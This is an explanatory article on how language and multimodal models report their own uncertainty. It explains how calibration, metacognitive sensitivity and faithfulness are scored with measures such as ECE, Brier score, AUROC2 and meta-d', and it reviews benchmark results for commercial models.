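# Calibrated self-reports of uncertainty in language models and multimodal systems

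## What does it mean for an AI system to report its own uncertainty?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question and, when asked, say how likely the answer is to be right. The probability or phrase they give is called their stated confidence. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also do this. For example, a model asked to read the speed limit from a photograph of a blurred road sign might answer "60 km/h" and state that it is 90% sure. Users need to know whether to rely on the answer, developers need to know when the system should withhold an answer or hand the case to a person, and researchers who study machine minds want to know whether a model has any access to its own states.

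### How the answer comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure then picks one, either always the likeliest or by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

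p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

A language model produces a statement of confidence by the same procedure as any other text. When it writes "90%", the 90 is a token with its own probability, and the model might have written "80%" on another run.

A picture enters the same loop. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026), the prevalent design brings images and text into a shared latent space, a common format of numerical vectors. Typically, a separate network called the image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each, and a connecting layer converts these into vectors like the ones that represent words. The language model then continues from them as it would from text. A blurred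 photograph is processed in the same way as a sharp one. Blur changes the values in the vectors and may make a 60 on the sign hard to tell from an 80, but the model receives no separate measure of sharpness. To report that the sign is hard to read, the model has to infer this from the vectors.

### Three places to read uncertainty

Suppose that, for the blurred sign, the model spreads its probability over possible answers like this (the numbers are invented):

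| Possible answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "60 km/h" | 0.35 | 60 |
| "The limit is 60" | 0.20 | 60 |
| "60" | 0.15 | 60 |
| "80 km/h" | 0.20 | 80 |
| "80" | 0.10 | 80 |

One way to measure the model's confidence is to multiply its token probabilities. The first token is "60" with probability 0.5, and "km/h" follows with probability 0.7, so the answer "60 km/h" has probability 0.35. Another way is to ask the question ten times and count the answers that agree. On average, seven of the ten will mean 60, however they phrase it, which gives a confidence of 0.70. The model's own report was 0.90. These measures range from 0.35, which suggests doubt, to 0.90, which suggests near certainty.

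The gap between 0.35 and 0.70 arises because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10" in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of ways to measure uncertainty in language models. The two strings are the same answer, but each has its own probability. Counting samples avoids the problem only if something, often a second model, first judges which answers mean the same. Multiple-choice questions avoid it without that step. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, restricts the next token to one of the option labels, such as A or B, and rescales the label probabilities to sum to one. If the sign question had the options 60 and 80, and the model answered without reasoning first, the token reading and the sampled reading should be nearly equal.

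The step from 0.70 to 0.90 is harder to explain. Token probabilities and agreement among samples both measure internal confidence, the certainty that an outsider can read from the model without asking it for a rating. The model generates its stated number as new text, and the way it works does not force that number to match either measure.

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question. On average, each of its main models stated a confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above its token confidence on the same questions. These models answered only 16 to 29% of the questions correctly, so we can infer little from them about the size of the gap in stronger models.

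Evidence conflicts on whether agreement among sampled answers measures a model's uncertainty better than its stated confidence does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement was roughly twice as good as stated confidence at distinguishing cases with different chances of success, though it took about ten times as much computation. But a model can repeat a mistake, so its samples can agree on a wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers matched the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. In this test, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did. Three samples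 allow only four possible agreement scores, which may explain part of the conflict, and eight or nine errors per model is a very small sample.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions and did not establish which is the better indicator of uncertainty. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), while stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to withhold, but both differences were within the margins of error.

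Researchers can also examine the vectors a model computes while producing its answer. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result. The agreement looked like certainty, but the internal vector lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Although this is only one illustrative case, it suggests that uncertainty can be present in a model's computation without showing in its answers.

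### What the uncertainty is about

Doubt about the blurred sign is perceptual uncertainty, which is doubt about what an image or other sensory input contains because the input is degraded, ambiguous or misleading. Doubt about the year a country introduced its speed limit is doubt about a fact, and a better photograph would not reduce it. One question can involve both. If a user asks what the fine is for passing this sign at 90 km/h, a model may misread the sign or recall the wrong fine, and the user cannot tell from a bare "80% sure" which to check.

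General knowledge can also affect a model's confidence about an image in a way that is harder to notice. If most signs on roads like the one pictured read 60, a model can answer 60 and usually be right without reading the sign. Its confidence would then be well founded, but it would come from what is typical of such roads rather than from the image.

Uncertainty is also commonly divided into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that no further information would remove, such as the outcome of a fair die before the throw. The boundary depends on what counts as available information. Liang and colleagues take an example from earlier work in machine learning, in which two classes of object that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once someone measures a second. Perceptual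 uncertainty can be either kind. If the photograph of the road sign is all anyone has, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because further study of road signs will not recover the lost detail. If the car can drive ten metres closer, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the closer view would remove it.

Once the setting is fixed, there is a standard way to divide the total. Imagine many models that all fit the same training data, with parameters θ that differ from one to the next. For an input x and output y,

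H[y | x] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

H is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for an even choice between two. The first term on the right is the average entropy of each model's own prediction, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the information that the choice of model carries about the output, which is the epistemic part. If two models each give the sign even odds of being 60 or 80, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of 60 and the other is certain of 80, their average prediction is still even odds and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic, because learning which model to believe would remove the uncertainty.

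Nobody can carry out this division exactly for large language models, because it requires a probability distribution over billions of parameters, and many companies do not release the parameters. Some researchers doubt that the scheme suits such models. A self-report of "50%" is the same in both cases, although looking for more information would be useful only in the second.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

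A model's report of its uncertainty could be accurate in at least three senses, and it can be accurate in one but not the others. Suppose a model reads 100 blurred signs and gets 70 right.

A model's reports of its uncertainty are calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that reads 100 signs, gets 70 right and says "70% sure" after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which signs to check.

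A developer who wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs a model with high metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its overall level of confidence. A model that reports 95% confidence after every right answer and 90% after every wrong one separates them perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated, since none of its 90% answers are right. The developer could use this model to pick out the doubtful cases, but could not use one whose confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

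Faithfulness is agreement between stated and internal confidence, whether or not either matches accuracy. If nine samples in ten give the answer 60 and the model states 90% confidence, the report is faithful even if such readings are right only half the time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on models' ability to monitor themselves, also separates faithfulness from calibration and notes that they can diverge whenever internal uncertainty doesn't match actual accuracy. Testing faithfulness requires no answer key, but it does require choosing an internal measure, and that choice can decide the result. In the invented example, a stated 70% would be faithful to the samples but far from the token probability of 0.35. A faithful report may still not draw on the internal state, since a model could judge from how a question looks that it is hard. Separate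 experiments are needed to test whether reports do draw on that state, a property called introspective access.

Research has concentrated on correctness. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test a measure of uncertainty against whether the answer was right, and 81 of those report only how well the measure ranks answers, which tests sensitivity. Six papers deal with faithfulness.

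### Where the question came from

The calibration of neural networks was already an established topic when, in 2022, researchers began to ask language models how confident they were. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) presented what they believed was the first model to express calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language. They objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty over how to word a claim, whereas a person who says "probably" is unsure whether the claim is true.

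Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right. They then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. Stated confidence had a squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, lower is better), against 37.4 for token probabilities and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had an error of 15.5, about the same as the constant guess (15.3) and worse than token probabilities (10.4). A model could also be calibrated by copying a well-calibrated speaker, but the researchers thought this unlikely because GPT-3's arithmetic abilities differ so much from a human's.

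*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested two measures of a model's uncertainty. For the first, a model proposed an answer and was then asked whether that answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "True" was called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks so did showing the model several of its own sampled answers. The second measure, P(IK), for "I know", came from an extra output trained to predict, before the model had proposed any answer, whether it would get a question right. P(IK) worked well on the kind of trivia it was trained on but generalized only partly to other tasks.

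Both quantities measure the model's internal confidence, although computing P(True) starts with asking the model a question. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state its chance of success as a percentage, but set the idea aside when early experiments showed no major gains.

Chat models revived interest in asking a model to state its confidence as a number. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers and tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. Many companies did not reveal those probabilities anyway. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked five chat models, with no extra training, for a numerical confidence and compared it with how often an answer came up in ten samples. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, calibration error (zero is perfect)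 fell from 0.078 with sampling to 0.024 with the stated number. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, it fell from 0.445 to 0.350, and to 0.198 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

Better calibration did not always make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, using the confidence the model stated as a number reduced calibration error on the trivia questions from 0.074 to 0.049. But it also lowered a score for how accurate the answers are when only the most confident ones are kept, from 0.915 to 0.839.

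Later comparisons have not settled which measure of uncertainty is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions and another in which agreement among samples did better than the model's stated confidence. Its own experiments suggest that such results conflict because the best measure can change with how the measures are evaluated, even when the answers stay the same.

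## How is a stated confidence scored?

To score a model's stated confidence, researchers give it questions with known answers. For each question, they record the model's confidence f, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. Every score condenses these pairs into a single number. Some scores measure calibration and others measure metacognitive sensitivity, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

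Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A states 90% confidence on every answer and gets 90% of them right. Model B gets 80% right, stating 95% confidence on every right answer and 60% on every wrong one.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into bins according to their stated confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin b, the average stated confidence conf(b) should match the share of right answers acc(b). ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its number of answers n(b) out of the total N:

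ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 80% of them, with a stated confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1.00, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin holds the other 20%, with a stated confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

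Model A gets a perfect score on this measure, although its reports are no more help in finding mistakes than a constant "70% sure" was with the blurred signs. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) compares such a subject to a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which also comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

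Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (f − c)²

A lower score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. Each of Model A's right answers scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Model B's right answers each score 0.0025 and its wrong ones 0.36, for an average of 0.074. Model B therefore scores slightly better, despite its worse calibration and ten extra mistakes.

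The main attraction of the Brier score is that a model cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q. The loss is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on what the model states. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated number is the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and Dayan includes the Brier score in this group. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30.

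Without the squaring, the loss would be the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. The same three statements would then have expected losses of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.30, and the model would minimize its expected loss by always claiming certainty.

ECE is not strictly proper. A model that is certain to be right on half of its questions and has a 60% chance on the other half could state 100% and 60% accordingly, or 80% throughout. Given enough questions, its ECE is 0 either way, but its Brier score is 0.12 if it states the separate probabilities and 0.16 if it states 80% throughout. For the same reason, the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a sensible basis for a training reward.

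A single Brier score doesn't show where the loss comes from. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, describe a way to split it into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n(b) / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))²

resolution = Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − acc)²

uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Here acc is the overall share of right answers. The split is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence. Reliability squares the same gaps that ECE uses, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and is largest when it is right half the time.

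Model A has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its whole score comes from its error rate. Model B has an uncertainty of 0.16, which its resolution of 0.16 cancels, leaving a reliability term of 0.074. Relabelling could remove that term. If every "95%" from Model B were read as 100% and every "60%" as 0%, its Brier score would fall to 0. In practice, the developer would have to learn the relabelling from one set of questions, and it might not hold for the next. Relabelling cannot help Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence.

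The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different ability. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is as well calibrated as Model A and just as uninformative, but its Brier score is 0.25 against Model A's 0.09. A skill score, 1 − Brier / uncertainty, can correct for this by comparing the Brier score with what a constant, calibrated forecast would get on the same answers. It is 0 for both Model A and the 50% model, and about 0.54 for Model B.

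### The area under the type-2 ROC curve

If the aim is to find the wrong answers, all that matters is how well stated confidence separates them from the right ones. Psychologists call a decision about the world, such as whether a sign reads 60 or 80, a type-1 decision, and a judgement about whether that decision was right a type-2 judgement. Measuring type-2 judgements starts with a threshold, and every answer with stated confidence above it counts as confident. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that count as confident, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes gives the type-2 ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). The area under this curve is called AUROC2.

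The area has a simple interpretation. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC2 is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC2 = P(f right > f wrong) + ½ × P(f right = f wrong)

Every draw is a tie for Model A, so its AUROC2 is 0.5, the value expected by chance. Model B's confidence is always higher for the right answer, so its AUROC2 is 1. If Model B's stated confidence had also been 95% for half of its wrong answers, half the draws would be ties and its AUROC2 would be 0.75.

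| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AUROC2 (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a person has time to check 20 of the 100 answers and correct any mistakes. Model A's confidence gives no reason to check one answer before another, so 20 checks will find two of its ten mistakes on average, leaving 92 right answers. With Model B, the person checks the 20 answers at 60% and finds all 20 mistakes, leaving 100 right answers. Model A is less useful here, even though it is better calibrated and made half as many mistakes. If nobody can check any answers, Model A is the better choice, since 90 of its answers are right.

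AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a badly calibrated model can still score a perfect 1.

Some studies report a plain correlation between confidence and correctness, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* did for its 50 science questions. Fleming and Lau advise against this because the correlation also changes with a subject's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Two subjects who are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones could get different correlations only because one is more cautious.

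### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

One weakness of AUROC2 is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why and suggests a correction.

Return to the blurred signs, and suppose that each one reads either 60 or 80 and the model must choose. The theory treats the evidence from each photograph as a point x on a line. Signs reading 60 produce points scattered in a bell curve around one average, and signs reading 80 produce points in an equally wide bell curve around a higher average. The model answers "80" when x lies above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and it can be estimated from the answers alone:

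d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signs reading 80 that the model calls "80", and the false-alarm rate is the share of signs reading 60 that it calls "80". d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, d′ is about 2. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell the signs apart. A general preference for answering "80" moves the cut-off and raises both rates, but it leaves d′ unchanged if the evidence for each kind of sign follows a bell curve of the same width.

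The same evidence can support a judgement of confidence, because an answer is more likely to be right the further x lies from the cut-off. With a d′ of 2 and the cut-off halfway between the averages, "80" is right 60% of the time when x is 0.2 above the cut-off and 98% of the time when x is 2 above it. An ideal observer would base its confidence on this distance. Its AUROC2 would be about 0.80 with a d′ of 2, and about 0.66 with a d′ of 1. The observer with a d′ of 1 also uses all its evidence, but it has less, so more of its right answers are lucky guesses that nothing could distinguish from its unlucky ones.

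Meta-d′ uses this relationship in reverse. Each value of d′ implies a particular type-2 ROC curve for an ideal observer. Given a subject's actual confidence ratings, researchers look for the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce them, and that value is the subject's meta-d′. Since it has the same units as d′, the two can be divided:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the subject used all the evidence behind the decision when rating confidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that the subject didn't use 30% of the evidence in the confidence rating. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if the subject notices more about the sign after answering.

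The correction can change which model scores higher. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) calculated the ratio for GPT-5 and two other models. In one case, a model on an easy task had a higher AUROC2 than another model on a harder task, but a lower ratio.

The ratio is an imperfect correction because it becomes extreme when d′ is close to zero and relies on the two bell curves describing the evidence reasonably well. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures from psychology and found that many still depend strongly on how well people perform the task. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning the same person could get rather different scores on different occasions. According to Servajean and Servajean, Rahnev still considers the ratio a good default.

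A more basic restriction is that d′ requires a choice between two options. "Is this sign 60 or 80?" has two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, from which researchers can calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. An open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't fit this format unless researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence rating as the response. But d′ and meta-d′ would then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli points out that this fixes their ratio near 1 whatever the model's confidence is like, with small departures from 1 only because the bell curves differ in width. Servajean and Servajean accept applying the method to open questions this way, but warn that some of its assumptions may then fail.

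### An information measure for open questions

Most questions that people put to chatbots are open, so a measure that needs no two-way choice would be useful. Dayan proposes one based on mutual information, which is the amount by which learning the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

I(correct; confidence) = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, as before. The first term is the uncertainty about correctness before anyone looks at the confidence, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by the first term gives the share of the uncertainty that the confidence removes:

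normalised metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Model A's confidence removes nothing, so its value is 0. Model B's removes everything, so its value is 1.

Dayan works through a real case, a person who judged whether a briefly shown striped patch tilted left or right. Of 998 judgements, 855 were right, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. Dayan divided the confidence ratings into high and low. Of the 420 judgements with high confidence, 415 were right, leaving 0.093 bits of uncertainty. Of the 578 with low confidence, 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The mutual information is

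0.593 − (420/998) × 0.093 − (578/998) × 0.793 = 0.094 bits

This is about 16% of the original 0.593. The person was clearly more accurate when confident, but most of the uncertainty about any single judgement remained.

Unlike AUROC2, the measure doesn't depend on the order of the confidence levels. A model that output "10%" after every right answer and "90%" after every wrong one would get the full score of 1, but an AUROC2 of 0. Small samples also inflate the measure, because confidence and correctness will match slightly by chance. The usual correction is to shuffle the confidence values among the answers many times, estimate how much information appears by chance, and subtract it.

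Dividing by the entropy of correctness adjusts for how often the model is right. Unlike dividing by d′, it doesn't account for how much evidence the model had for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Dayan describes a second version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. That version is closer to metacognitive efficiency in the strict sense, but it needs d′, so it can't be used for open questions.

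### A study corrected twice

Cacioli applied the information measure to four open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They were two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a Mistral model and Google's Gemma 2. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, for 224,000 trials in total. The study measured internal confidence, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the results do not show how informative the models' own statements of confidence would have been.

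In the current version of the paper, the most informative model's confidence carries 1.98 times as much information about correctness as the least informative model's. Gemma 2 has the least informative confidence on both sets of questions. All four models' confidence is least informative on science and technology, and the differences between subjects can be large. For example, Gemma 2's value is 0.079 for science and technology and 0.275 for popular culture. Changing the temperature altered the models' accuracy, but for three of the four it hardly affected how informative their confidence was.

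Cacioli also measured accuracy when each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2 and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3, which went from less accurate than Gemma 2 to more accurate. The untuned Llama 3 gained the most of these three, rising from 47.8% to 74.0%, but was still the least accurate of them. Ranking all four models by information gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gain. AUROC2 also gave that order, so in this study the newer measure led to the same conclusion as the older one.

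The paper's main claim about how the models compare has changed twice. The first version used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli then realised that this fixes the ratio near 1 and switched to the information measure, which reversed the comparison between models. The second version reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. The ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by information, from Mistral's model, the least accurate (42.7% accuracy, 0.328 information), to Gemma 2, the most accurate (60.0%, 0.143).

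This second result came largely from the program that marked the answers. It accepted a reply if it exactly matched a listed answer or closely resembled one as a string of characters. A long reply that contained the right answer could fail both tests, so the program penalised the most long-winded model. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the perfect inverse ordering disappeared. The rank correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on one set of questions, which means little with four models, and zero on the other. Mistral's values fell most. In geography, for example, its information dropped from 0.315 to 0.184, while the other three models' values changed by less than 0.03.

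Cacioli checked a further sample by hand and found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program had rejected were right. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Another correction may well leave the large differences between models in place, but it may change the order of models with similar values.

### Choices that change a score

Marking errors can distort a score even if they affect only right answers. Suppose an automatic marker rejects 10 of Model B's 80 right answers. Those ten now count as mistakes made with 95% confidence, so Model B's AUROC2 falls from 1 to 0.83 and its ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.18. Marking errors can also make confidence look better than it is. If a marker tends to reject long replies and token probabilities vary with reply length, those probabilities will help to predict the marker's verdict even if they don't predict whether an answer is right.

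Human markers do not remove the problem entirely. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the replies they both marked. They had more trouble classifying confidence expressed in words as hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). On their first attempt, their kappa was only 0.498, on a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions, they marked the replies again and agreed on all of them.

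The choice of bins affects ECE. Model B's score of 0.16 depends on its two confidence levels falling into separate bins. With just two bins, below and above 50%, all 100 answers would land in the upper one. The average confidence there is 0.88 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE would be 0.08. The score is halved because the model's slight underconfidence on right answers offsets some of its overconfidence on wrong ones.

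Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70%, it will often get six or eight right, and the gap in that bin will average 0.11 through chance alone. ECE takes the absolute size of each gap, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. The information measure also depends on the bins. In two simulated cases, Dayan kept four confidence levels but spaced them evenly, and the result rose from 0.10 to 0.12 bits in one and fell from 0.62 to 0.60 in the other. Finer bins are of limited use if the model states only a few values. Dai (2026), cited by Cacioli, found that over 78% of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of three round numbers.

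A model that answers most questions correctly can score well even if its confidence reports are uninformative. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. The simplest score is how often a model's yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. Of three commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 90.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, at 81.9%. But Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 92.7% by saying yes every time.

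Park and colleagues therefore also calculated a type-2 d′, which applies the formula for d′ to the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates. Claude came first with 0.95, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.2 with 0.94, and Gemini came last with 0.68, which reversed the order of the top and bottom models. Fleming and Lau object that type-2 d′ assumes equal bell curves for right and wrong answers, which is usually false, so a general tendency towards high or low confidence can still affect it.

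AUROC2 is also hard to estimate precisely when a model makes few mistakes. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, its AUROC2 depends on where the two wrong answers rank by confidence. A precise estimate for a strong model requires many more questions or harder ones.

Finally, a model may decline to answer. Suppose it declines 20 of 100 questions and answers the other 80 with 90% confidence, getting 72 right. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the model has the same scores as Model A, a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC2 of 0.5. If the researcher counts each refusal as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence, the Brier score improves to 0.072 and AUROC2 rises to 0.86.

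Leaving refusals out of the score ignores the doubt that a model expresses by declining. It also means that a model that declines hard questions is scored on an easier set than one that attempts everything. But counting refusals as wrong assumes that the model would have failed all 20 questions, which nobody has tested. *Wrong with Confidence* treats refusals as a separate category, neither right nor wrong, and counts a reply as an answer only if it commits to at least one candidate.

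## How accurate are language models about what they know?

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The best recent models' stated confidence is close to their accuracy on short questions that they mostly answer correctly, but some of these models are far too confident on very hard questions.

### Fifteen commercial models on one test

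*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 commercial models on 200 four-option questions, which were kept private so that no model could have been trained on them. A quarter of the questions are spatial, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. A quarter are calculations where one slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models were told to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered all the questions three times, and one human volunteer answered them once.

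| | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
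| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing every time and always stating 25% confidence. That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because a guesser is wrong three times out of four, which makes the outcome fairly predictable. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore scores worse than the baseline, at 0.191, even though its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

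The skill score, which compares a model with a constant, calibrated forecast, is a fairer measure. Calculated from the published averages, it is about 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same raw score, 0.103, but Gemini's is due more to being right and Claude's more to recognising when it might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has a skill score of −0.48, so the constant forecast would have served its users much better. Nearly all its stated values were close to 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy hardly differed between the two groups.

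Within each family and generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Newer models did not always beat older ones, since Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence, but some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out, which would make the questions easier than intended.

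How the benchmark treats refusals also affects the scores. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined some of the book questions, mostly because of copyright, and the benchmark counts each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano declined 18.7% of all questions, so it was scored as a well-calibrated guesser on many questions where it had not expressed any uncertainty.

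### Harder questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
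| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 5.7% | 83% |

The two best models on ConfidenceBench have ECEs of 7 and 9 points there, but errors of 46 and 50 points in this table. The squaring cannot explain a difference that large, though faulty answer keys may explain some of it. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the listed answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

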